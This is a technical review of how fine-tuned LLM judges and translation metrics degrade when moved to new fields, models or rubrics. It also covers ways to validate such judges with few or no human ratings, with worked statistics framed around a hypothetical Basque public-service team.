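One pass over the direct assessments produced nearly all of the improvement in both fields. Going from one to eight passes over the MQM ratings then lowered performance by 0.01 in each field. COMET was never a strong judge of biomedical translations, so it had no such skill to lose. Replaying old data or stopping earlier would therefore have helped little.

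Continued training of the underlying language model on biomedical text didn't help COMET either, although it improved BERTScore. Ratings from the target field did help. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training raised its correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328, so the first 1,000 produced almost two-thirds of that gain.

The biomedical data cover only one field, and they differed from WMT in more than vocabulary. Raters found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% in WMT, and the errors they found were more often about fluency and less often about accuracy. A judge that had learned to look for WMT's typical errors would have had fewer of them to find in the biomedical segments.

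#### Newer translation judges

Many newer metrics are built on better language models but train on much the same ratings. MetricX-25, which Google describes in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), builds on Gemma 3 and trains on WMT ratings from 2015 to 2023. According to *M-Prometheus* (2025), most translation metrics still struggle in certain fields, notably literature, where a judge has to consider a long passage as a whole. Prometheus 2 is close to random on literary translation, while a prompted GPT-4 judge does well.

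*COMET-poly* (Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested a metric that judges each translation with the help of a similar sentence that people have already rated, using that sentence's translation and score as extra input. On WMT's 2024 texts, one such example raised the Kendall correlation from 0.079 to 0.116. In a first test on a new field, the improvement was slight. A prompted 70B model with no examples reached 0.199 on the WMT texts, so the method mainly suits teams that need a small, fast judge. Its advantage over fine-tuning is that a team can add new ratings without retraining.

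One sign of this kind of weakness is that the judge's disagreements with another judge cluster in one type of text. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), the metric XCOMET-XL and a prompted judge disagreed on 21–50% of cases in conversation and social media, but on only about 10% in more formal texts. Some of the translations that XCOMET-XL scored lower were better but more informal. The reference translations were also rather formal, which may partly explain the lower scores. The Basque team could sort its answers by topic and style, score them with both its trained judge and a prompted one, and read the answers in the group where the two disagree most.

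### Detectors of false answers in new fields

Research on hallucination, when a model confidently states something false, offers more recent evidence. The transfer problem is similar, but the evidence about judges is only indirect, because many of the detectors use the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer, whereas a judge reads the text.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on the neuron activity of five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used six datasets and tested every detector on all six. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.783 on the dataset a detector was trained on and 0.563, not far above chance, on the others. The datasets differ in task as well as subject. The legal task is to give the holding of a case, the financial one is to classify a phrase as positive or negative, and the programming one is to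 decide whether code is vulnerable. A wrong answer can mean something quite different in each, so the poor transfer is better evidence about changing the task than about changing the subject.

*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) separates the two better. Its detectors were trained on general question answering and tested on biomedical questions. The best one, which used only the part of the answer's internal representation that doesn't overlap with the question's, had the smallest gap to a detector trained on biomedical data. That part is presumably less tied to the subject.

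Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, also looked for a signal that doesn't depend on the subject. They continued the conversation after the model's first answer and measured how abruptly its uncertainty jumped from turn to turn. Conversations that began with a false answer had larger jumps in every field they tried, and a detector based on these jumps transferred better than the detectors they compared it with. The training data also mattered. Detectors trained on CoQA, a set of multi-turn conversations, often transferred relatively well.

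### A cut-off that no longer fits

Sometimes a judge ranks answers fairly well in the new field but accepts or rejects far too many. In an extreme case from *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions. Cut-offs chosen in fields with many hallucinations gave F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such fields, but 0.06 on the commonsense questions.

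Those figures depend heavily on how common hallucinations are. If a fraction $p$ of answers is false, a program that flags every answer has a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1 + p}.$$

This gives 0.96 for the scientific questions and 0.05 for the commonsense ones. A score of 0.06 is about what a detector would get by flagging everything, and even 0.85 may reflect little skill, because indiscriminate flagging can look like good detection when nearly all answers are bad.

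A team can spot this problem early by checking what share of answers its judge rejects. Suppose the judge rejected 40% of the source answers and also rejects 40% of the Basque ones. If a quick reading suggests that only about one in twenty of the Basque answers is wrong, the cut-off is in the wrong place. A sudden surplus of top marks, such as Zubiaga and colleagues saw in their 70B judge, is a sign that the judge is too lenient. Until people have rated a sample, it is safer to use the scores only to rank answers, for instance to decide which ones a person should read first.

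### Narrowing into a classifier

Fine-tuning a general language model on one kind of judgment can make it less able to follow a new rubric or answer in a new format. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, ran four fine-tuned judges on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM had learned to compare two answers, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both.

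| Judge | JudgeLM's pairs, accuracy | PandaLM's pairs, accuracy | Prometheus's scores, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Prometheus did worse than guessing when it had to compare two answers, though it kept some ability to tell which was better. When Huang and colleagues had it score each answer separately, as it was trained to do, and then compared the scores, its accuracy rose to 54.2% on JudgeLM's pairs and 45.3% on PandaLM's. Using a judge in its training format is therefore an easy partial remedy.

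On its own test, Prometheus agreed with GPT-4's labels better than a prompted GPT-4 did. It had learned the habits of that dataset, which a general model has no way of knowing. (At least three of the four judges learned from GPT models' verdicts, so the study is weaker evidence about human ratings.)

The judges also favored polished answers over better ones. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is longer or more fluent. On its four adversarial sets, the fine-tuned judges chose correctly 17% to 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 chose correctly 64% to 77% of the time.

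The results on specific criteria are the most worrying for anyone with their own rubric. Huang and colleagues asked Auto-J to judge whether summaries were factually accurate. It was right 53.1% of the time when the prompt named that criterion and 53.5% with its usual general prompt. Changing the prompt also made little difference in most of their other tests, and they conclude that the judges had stopped following instructions. That conclusion is too strong for Auto-J, whose accuracy at picking the safer of two answers rose from 71.8% to 86.9% with a prompt adapted to that criterion.

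Asking JudgeLM and PandaLM for reasoning had no effect, and they kept to the output format they had learned. Adding rated examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's pairs from 68.2% to 41.1%. But the same kind of examples also lowered GPT-4's accuracy there, from 75.8% to 64.9%, so fine-tuning can't fully explain JudgeLM's drop.

Huang and colleagues suspected that the judges had turned into simple classifiers, so they trained DeBERTa, a language model about a twentieth of the size, on the same data to output only a verdict. It reached 81.3% on JudgeLM's pairs, almost matching JudgeLM, and did nearly as well as Prometheus on scoring. Its verdicts also matched those of a 7B model trained on the same data far more closely than they matched GPT-4's. The larger models' general abilities had evidently added little to what they learned from the training data. DeBERTa did much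 worse on Auto-J's test, probably because many texts in that test were too long for it.

These are small judges from 2023, each trained on narrow data, and broad mixtures such as FLAMe's are meant to prevent this problem. The Basque team can check its own judge without ratings by scoring the same answers under two rubrics that should give different results, such as "Is this correct?" and "Is this brief?". If the scores hardly change, the judge is not using the rubric.

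Passing the least certain cases to a stronger model, as Subramanian did, also worked for these judges. Huang and colleagues measured confidence by how concentrated the judge's probabilities were as it wrote its verdict, then adjusted for the base model's confidence on the same text. Sending the less confident half of cases to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average accuracy on four test sets from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached when it judged every case.

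### Ageing

A judge's training data stays the same while developers replace the models it grades. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this degrades the judge's performance. The study collected solutions to olympiad-style mathematics problems from weaker, mostly older models, which were right 17–26% of the time, and from stronger ones, which were right 42–50% of the time. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model and had to pick the correct one in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on raters' taste, so only the texts change between the two groups.

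The table shows accuracy on new questions. The trained judges learned from GPT-4o's written judgments, through a combination of supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

| Judge | Untrained, on stronger answers | Trained on weaker answers, on weaker answers | Trained on weaker answers, on stronger answers | Trained on stronger answers, on stronger answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
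| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

All three trained judges did worse when the answers came from stronger models. The untrained judges also did worse, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so part of the drop is because mistakes in stronger models' solutions are harder to spot. A fairer measure of ageing is how much a judge gains from training on stronger answers instead of weaker ones. Here that gain was 4.0 to 7.6 points. (The paper's text gives the 7.6 for Mistral-24B with DPO alone, but its results table gives 4.4.) On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the gain was 3 to 4 points.

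A judge trained on answers from older, weaker models is still much better than an untrained one. Mistral-24B scored 65.2% on the stronger answers after training on weaker ones, compared with 38.0% with no training. Judges trained on stronger answers did almost as well on weaker answers as judges trained on those weaker answers, and Ministral did better. If the Basque team can choose between two similar sources, it should take the one with answers from more recent models.

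The judges had more difficulty with new questions than with new answers to familiar ones. Singh and colleagues also tested them on fresh solutions to problems from the training set. When training and testing both used stronger answers, Mistral-24B was right 81.3% of the time on familiar problems and 71.1% on new ones. The untrained model did equally well on both sets, so the new problems weren't harder. The judge had probably learned something about the training problems, perhaps including their answers. None of the Basque service's questions will be in the source data, so the team should expect results like the lower figure.

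Updating an old judge takes less compute than training a new one, but it improved the judge less. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weaker answers and gave them one further pass over stronger ones. They report that this nearly matched training from scratch for Ministral and Mistral-24B. Their results table doesn't support this for new questions, where the extra pass raised Mistral-24B from 65.4% to 66.1%, compared with 69.7% for a judge trained from scratch, and left Ministral unchanged. Llama closed just under half of its gap with a judge trained from scratch.

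Detectors that read a model's internal activity can fail abruptly when the model changes. *CHORD* (2026) describes a small test in which detectors trained on one of three 8B models fell to nearly chance level on the other two. This is expected, because separately trained models need not store the same information in the same place. A service that uses such a detector has to retrain it whenever it changes the model that generates its answers. A judge that reads only text can usually stay in use, but it is worth comparing with a strong prompted judge again after each model change. If the two agree noticeably less than before, the trained judge may be out of date.

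### Reliance on a cue

The failures so far mostly show up as mediocre results, but a judge that relies on a cue can have perfect results. A cue is a feature that happens to go with the right verdict in the training data. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found judges like this in failure attribution, where the judge reads the log of an AI agent's run and names the step at which the run went wrong.

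In one example, an agent playing a text game declares that a book is ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step records that the book wasn't there. A judge should find this error by comparing the steps. But the benchmark's designers created the errors by inserting an instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run continue. In this game, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so the faulty step was the last one with reasoning in 310 of the 311 runs. A program could find it by picking the last step with any reasoning, whatever the content.

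Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on these labels. On runs of games they hadn't trained on, the judges found 99.7–100% of the errors, while a prompted GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. Xu and Gao then had another model write plausible reasoning for all the empty steps after the error, which left the error's location, and therefore the correct answer, unchanged.

| Judge | Accuracy lost after the change, in points |
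|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 35.7 and 30.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 9.0 |

The added text explains only a small part of the fine-tuned judges' losses, because the prompted judges lost little from it. Adding the same bland sentence to each empty step separated the two groups less clearly, so the kind of edit matters. A team that sees no change after one harmless edit can't conclude that its judge is sound.

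At most 8.4% of the judges' earlier answers moved to the end of the run, so the judges were not simply picking the last step with reasoning. The other wrong answers landed at various points after the error, mostly late in the run. Because the new answers varied, the measure should count every changed verdict, whatever it changed to.

These labels came from inserted errors, so the result applies most directly to constructed pairs like those the Basque team might make from its own answers. Another of Xu and Gao's benchmarks, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and ones that agents made naturally. A classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B found 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the inserted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Part of the classifier's gap may come from differences in subject, because every programming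 error in the test was inserted, while most of the natural errors came from other tasks. Among the 68 failures in agentic tasks, the gap shrank to 8.5 points, which could be due to chance.

Human ratings can contain cues too. If the answers the source raters preferred usually had bullet points, a judge could learn to count bullet points and still do well on held-out source data. Using unrated target texts doesn't remove this risk, as the "pick whatever isn't a fruit" example showed for DIAL. The most suspicious sign is a result that seems too good, especially from a small model on a task where strong prompted models do poorly. The Basque team can try to match the result with a crude method, such as a word-count rule or a classifier given the answer without the question. If that does about as well, the score doesn't show that the judge has checked anything. The remedy is to remove the cue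 from the training data or vary it so that it no longer correlates with the right verdict.

### Signs and checks

| Failure | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in a new field | Disagreement with a prompted judge clusters in some topics or styles | Read the disputed answers in those groups |
| Cut-off in the wrong place | An implausible share of answers passes or fails | Have people rate a random sample and reset the cut-off |
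| Narrowed into a classifier | Scores stay the same whatever the rubric asks for | Score the same answers under two very different rubrics |
| Ageing | Agreement with a prompted judge drops after the service changes its model | Compare the two judges on answers from before and after the change |
| Reliance on a cue | Near-perfect scores on source data | Make several edits that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how many verdicts change |

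## Checking the judge with no target ratings, then with a few

A judge can show none of these warning signs and still agree poorly with people. The Basque team can rule out some bad judges with further tests that need no ratings of its own answers. To find out how good the remaining judges are, the team needs people to rate some answers, and even a hundred ratings leave more uncertainty than one might hope.

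### Leaving out one source at a time

Without target ratings, the closest a team can get to testing its judge on the target task is to train it on all the source datasets but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) did this for reading comprehension in *MOCHA*. For about $6,000, they had crowdworkers score 40,000 answers from six question-answering datasets on how well each answer matched a reference answer. They then trained LERC, a BERT-based judge that reads the passage, question, reference and answer. They also chose the training settings without using the left-out dataset, so the results are a fair guide for a team with no target ratings.

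The table shows correlations with human scores on validation data. The comparison judge is BERT trained on STS-B, the sentence-similarity ratings mentioned earlier.

| Dataset tested | Trained on STS-B | LERC, this dataset left out | LERC, this dataset included |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.805 |
| MCScript | 0.364 | 0.666 | 0.816 |
| CosmosQA | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| SocialIQA | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.820 |
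| DROP | 0.690 | 0.760 | 0.796 |
| Quoref | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.794 |

Ratings of answer correctness transferred well to datasets left out of training. On the separate test data, LERC's correlation with human ratings averaged 0.751 when each dataset was left out in turn, compared with 0.676 for the STS-B judge, although LERC scored slightly lower on DROP and Quoref. Including the dataset's own ratings raised the validation correlation by 0.06 on average, but the gain ranged from 0.01 on CosmosQA to 0.15 on MCScript, so a test that left out only CosmosQA would have suggested that target ratings were hardly worth buying.

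These results predict performance on a new task only if that task resembles the sources about as much as the sources resemble one another. That was a reasonable assumption in MOCHA, where the crowdworkers followed the same instructions for all six datasets, so there was little labelling shift. The Basque team's sources come from different groups of raters, so its test is more realistic in that respect. But if all the sources are in English, none of the results covers Basque. With ratings in several languages, the team could leave out one language at a time. The worst result is safer to plan around than the average.

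Source ratings can also show whether a judge needs all of its input. Chen and colleagues trained versions of LERC on parts of the input, without its usual first stage of training on multiple-choice questions. A version given only the reference and the answer reached 0.742, while one that also received the question and passage reached 0.726. The judge had apparently learned to score answers without using the passage, even though some answers can't be checked without it.

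### Damaging good answers

Another test is to damage known good answers in specific ways and see whether their scores fall. Chen and colleagues wrote 200 pairs of similar answers by hand and had people score both. For one pair, the passage describes Taylor giving Kendall a raise, and the answers are "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor". LERC scored the better answer higher 80.3% of the time and the STS-B judge did so 66.6% of the time, while metrics that count shared words did little better than guessing.

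The test on pairs can rank datasets differently than correlation does. Among the four datasets used for the pairs, LERC had its lowest correlation on MCScript (0.694 on test data) but its best result on pairs (87.3%). On CosmosQA, it had its highest correlation (0.824) but its worst result on pairs (72.6%). With 50 pairs per dataset, chance could explain part of the reversal, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other.

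For the Basque service, the team could test the judge with the same kinds of edits used in constructed training pairs, such as changing a deadline. If the score doesn't change, the judge can't be trusted to check deadlines. If it falls, the judge can detect that kind of error, at least when it is as obvious as the inserted one. Like the training pairs, this test can't measure what users prefer.

The edits can also make the test too easy. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that labels based on how an item was made, rather than on anyone reading it, can be entirely correct but useless for validation. For example, if every damaged answer has lost a sentence, a program that prefers the longer answer gets 100%, and a judge could get 100% the same way. The team should therefore try the same crude rules here as when looking for cues. If length identifies the bad answers, some of the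 edits should make the bad answer longer or leave its length unchanged.

### Consistency and agreement between judges

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order shouldn't change the winner. Each time it does, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other. If this happens on a share $f$ of the pairs, then accuracy averaged over both orders can be at most

$$1 - \tfrac{f}{2}.$$

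A judge that changes its verdict on 30% of pairs is therefore at most 85% accurate, and the team can work this out without any ratings. The test gives no lower limit on accuracy, though, because a judge that always picks the longer answer never changes its verdict, however often it is wrong.

Scoring the same answers repeatedly has the same weakness, because a judge that gives every answer a 3 is perfectly stable.

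Comparing the distribution of scores before and after fine-tuning can reveal a drift towards the top marks, like the one in Zubiaga and colleagues' large judge, or a judge that has stopped using most of the scale. Before training, the Qwen judges that Janusko and colleagues tested gave mostly 1s and 2s for toxicity, while people gave mostly 4s and 5s. But a more natural distribution doesn't mean that the judge has learned the task. Shuffling a judge's scores among the answers would make them worthless without changing the distribution. Janusko and colleagues also found that placing random, untrained vectors in front of the prompt sometimes improved a badly miscalibrated judge.

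Comparing two judges also gives a lower limit on their combined error. If they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 20%. If they agree on everything, they may both be right or may share the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 of them at telling valid from invalid labels, and 26% of the invalid ones were missed by every model. If their mistakes were independent, all 14 would miss only about 2% of the invalid labels, even if each model missed three-quarters of them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* compared six judges with people on two benchmarks, and on both, all six scored longer answers lower than people did. The judges also shared many other biases.

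Reading only the answers on which judges disagree would therefore miss the mistakes they share.

### When the raters disagree

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) is about tasks that people have rated but that may have no single correct rating. Its methods still need human ratings, so they help the Basque team decide how to collect ratings, but not how to check the judge without any.

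Suppose a rater thinks "toxic" and "not toxic" are both reasonable labels for a comment but has to choose one. People may tend to choose "not toxic" while a judge tends to choose "toxic", so they appear to disagree even though both would have accepted either label. The usual practice of treating the majority label as the truth hides this ambiguity.

Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models on a set of online comments and report that the usual approach can select a judge 34% worse than the best one available. In that case, the selected judge agreed with people about which comments to block 55% of the time, while the best judge agreed 84% of the time. This result depends on the assumption that 30% of the raters who chose "not toxic or hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they assumed 20% or less, the usual approach selected the best judge. The dataset doesn't show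 the true figure.

Their simulations suggest two inexpensive improvements. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. Adding an option such as "maybe", for items where more than one label is reasonable, made one rating per item about as useful as three without it. The Basque team could add this option to its form and have several people rate at least some of the answers.

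### What a hundred ratings can settle

Suppose the team has 100 answers rated and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.40 with the human ones. To find the margin of error, convert the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}.$$

Here $z$ is 0.424 with a standard error of 0.102, which gives a 95% interval from 0.225 to 0.623. Converting back to a correlation gives an interval from about 0.22 to 0.55, so the judge could be anywhere from nearly useless to fairly good.

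Comparing two judges is harder still. Suppose the prompted model's true correlation is 0.40 and training has raised it to 0.50, about the size of the gain that Zubiaga and colleagues' small judge made in Basque. On the $z$ scale the difference is 0.126. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard 5% test, the difference has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. If the team tests each judge on a separate set of $n$ answers, the standard error is $\sqrt{2/(n-3)}$, so

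$$n \approx 3 + 2\left(\frac{2.8}{0.126}\right)^2 \approx 990.$$

Testing both judges on the same answers takes far fewer ratings than testing them on separate answers, because an unusual sample affects both judges in similar ways. The reduction depends on how closely the judges' scores correlate, which the team can measure without any ratings.

| Test design | Ratings needed to separate 0.40 from 0.50 |
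|---|---|
| Separate answers for each judge | About 1,000 per judge |
| Same answers, judges' scores correlate at 0.5 | About 590 |
| Same answers, judges' scores correlate at 0.8 | About 250 |

Most teams can't collect enough ratings to detect smaller gains. Distinguishing 0.40 from 0.43 would take about 1,400 ratings, even if the two judges' scores correlated at 0.9.

Published checks are often about this small. In *FACTUM* (2026), two people checked a citation judge on 100 verdicts, 50 for each of two models. The judge's average agreement with them was a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, close to the 0.71 between the two people, and the paper treats this as confirmation that the judge is reliable. For the model with the lower kappa, 0.64, the margin of error is about ±0.2 if the two verdicts were equally common.

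A hundred ratings are still well worth having, because they can reveal serious failures and correct a constant offset in the judge's scores. If the judge's errors on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, we can estimate the average error to within about 0.2 points, which is enough to reset a badly placed pass mark.

The team should draw the sample at random from the service's real answers, because a sample of disputed answers would make the judge look worse than it is. If the judge's job is to compare versions of the service, the sample should include versions that are close in quality. Xu, Gaur and colleagues found in *The Progress Illusion* that judges' correlations with human judgments were worryingly low when the systems being compared performed similarly.

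### Combining a few ratings with many scores

Often the team needs to know how good its service is overall, not whether each verdict is right. It can estimate this from the judge's scores on thousands of answers, then correct the estimate with a few human ratings. *ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) used this method, called prediction-powered inference, to evaluate systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

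ARES generates training data for its judges. A language model writes questions and answers from the target task's documents, then produces bad examples by pairing questions with the wrong passages or answers and by writing contradictory answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained small judges on this data and recommend using at least 150 human ratings to correct them.

Let $f(x)$ be the judge's verdict on an answer, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let $y$ be the human verdict. With $N$ unrated answers $\tilde x_j$ and $n$ rated ones $x_i$, the estimate of the true pass rate is

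$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - f(x_i)\big).$$

The first part is the judge's pass rate on everything, and the second is its average error on the rated sample. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n}},$$

so when $N$ is large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from how much the judge's errors vary.

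In an invented example, the Basque team has 10,000 unrated answers and 200 rated ones. People passed 140 of the rated answers, so the estimated pass rate from the ratings alone is 70%, plus or minus 6.4 percentage points. The table shows what two judges would add to this estimate.

| | Weaker judge | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the 10,000 answers | 82% | 77% |
| Passed, out of the 200 rated answers | 160 | 150 |
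| Bad answers passed | 28 | 11 |
| Good answers failed | 8 | 1 |
| Average error to correct | −10 points | −5 points |
| Corrected pass rate | 72% ± 5.8 | 72% ± 3.4 |
| Human ratings that would be as precise alone | About 240 | About 690 |

Both corrected estimates are 72%, even though the judges' uncorrected estimates differed by five points. The better judge helps as much as nearly 500 extra ratings would. The weaker judge agrees with people on 82% of answers but helps only as much as about 40 extra ratings.

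In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

#### How well it worked in ARES

To test the rankings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine artificial systems per dataset, with true success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. The figures below are Kendall correlations with the true ranking, averaged over two judging questions on each of three datasets.

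| Human ratings used for correction | Average Kendall correlation |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.94 |

On the same six tests, the uncorrected judge averaged 0.88. The correction therefore made the ranking worse with 150 ratings or fewer, and the team would have needed more than 200 to improve on the raw scores. A single correction shared by all nine systems would have shifted every estimate equally and left the order unchanged, so the corrections must have differed between systems. With few ratings, they would have been noisy.

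In another test, an estimate made using a judge that was right only 62.5% of the time put the share of faithful answers at 47.8%, when the true figure was 45.8%. This small error is weak evidence that the judge helped, because the estimate also used 200 human ratings, which on their own would usually come within 7 points of the true figure.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried judges trained on one dataset and used on another. One was only 28.4% accurate on the new dataset, yet the ranking of the nine systems still had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. Low accuracy doesn't rule out a good ranking. If 80% of the answers are good, a judge that passes one good answer in ten and no bad ones is 28% accurate, but its pass rate still rises with a system's quality. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit the correction for the good ranking, but they don't report how these transferred judges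 ranked the systems without it.

The method worked poorly under larger shifts. The ranking correlation was 0.33 when a judge trained on English questions was used in other languages, and 0.28 when it was used on code. The judge was built on a small model from 2021, so a current multilingual model might do better, but the Basque team could still run into the same problem.

The ratings used for correction should come from people. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues replaced them with 500 labels from GPT-4, the ranking got worse in five of six tests.

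#### Correcting for the judge's error rates

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a related correction. Let $q_1$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes, $q_0$ the share of bad answers that it fails, and $\hat p$ its overall pass rate. The corrected pass rate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge passes 90% of acceptable answers ($q_1 = 0.9$) and fails 70% of unacceptable ones ($q_0 = 0.7$). If it passes 60% of all answers, the true pass rate is 50%. The team would estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from its rated sample.

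The denominator measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad. If it is 0.05, a 2-point error in the judge's pass rate becomes a 40-point error in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using one rated sample to correct scores for several systems, because a judge may be worse at separating good answers from bad for one system than for another. In its biology example, several methods identified the wrong system as better with high confidence. So if the Basque team changes the model behind its service, it should have people rate some of the new model's answers before reusing an old correction.

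### Using the ratings to improve the judge

A few ratings can also improve the judge's individual verdicts. The easiest way is to correct its scores without changing the model. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* does this with a method called Bridge, which assumes that people and the judge respond to the same underlying quality but turn it into scores differently. On a five-point scale, the simplest form of Bridge estimates four boundaries between scores and one factor that stretches or shrinks the judge's scale. A small sample can be enough to estimate these five numbers.

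The paper tests Bridge with 20 to 320 human ratings, six judges and two benchmarks, and repeats each test with ten random samples. The corrected scores were consistently more accurate than the raw ones, and their probabilities were better calibrated. Putting rated examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly by comparison. But the simple form of Bridge's correction can't reorder the answers, except by reversing the whole scale, so it can fix a misplaced pass mark but not a bad ranking. To reorder them, Bridge has to include features such as answer length, which take more ratings to fit.

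Fine-tuning can change the order. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, trained a judge with 1.7 billion parameters on answers to questions about the Singapore Prison Service. Seven models answered 97 questions, giving 679 answers, and experts scored each one twice on six criteria. The judge's agreement with the experts reached 0.577 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.246 for the best prompted GPT model. (The paper's abstract gives the advantage as 0.23, but its results give 0.33.)

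That figure is probably too high. Wang and Lee made extra training examples by rewording and rearranging the originals before they split the data into training and test sets, so versions of the same answer could have ended up in both. Without the extra examples, the best result was 0.438. This is safer evidence, although the two sets could still share questions. Training on a few hundred rated answers still gave a large gain over prompting.

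Judges trained for a single search topic can do better still. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate judge for each topic on one person's decisions about which documents were relevant. With 64 decisions per topic, the judges' agreement with that person's other decisions was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, and with 256 it was 0.88. Prompted models reached only 0.32 to 0.58, mainly because they judged far more documents relevant than the people did.

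Sixty-four decisions is a small number for one topic, but the test covered 54 topics, which brings the total to about 3,500. A judge trained on one topic isn't valid for another. The prompted models were also better at comparing systems than you would expect from their low agreement. When Gienapp and colleagues ranked search engines by their top ten results, the trained judges' advantage was small and often not statistically significant. Training a judge for each topic would suit the Basque service if a few questions, such as how to renew a licence, made up much of its traffic.

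Janusko and colleagues trained their soft prompts on 9,615 rated replies, so their study doesn't show what a small sample could do. The prompts improved on the untrained judge in all 12 combinations of model and quality, and the best one beat two hosted GPT judges on all three qualities. The study also offers some evidence about borrowed ratings. On ToxiGen, the second toxicity dataset, three of the four untrained judges had negative agreement with people. After training on the first dataset alone, the two larger judges reached 0.62 and 0.41. But both datasets cover toxicity, and Janusko and colleagues knew to reverse the scale of one of them.

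Whichever method the team chooses, it can't measure the result on ratings it used for fitting. ARES doesn't fully separate the two, because it uses the same human ratings to decide when to stop training and to correct the scores afterwards. With 300 ratings, the Basque team could divide them into five groups by question, fit the correction on four groups and test it on the fifth, then rotate until each group has served as the test. If the judge still ranks answers badly after that, further ratings are best used for fine-tuning. In Yan's summary experiment, the value of the first training stage became clear with about 800 labels, and 1,000 biomedical ratings noticeably improved COMET.
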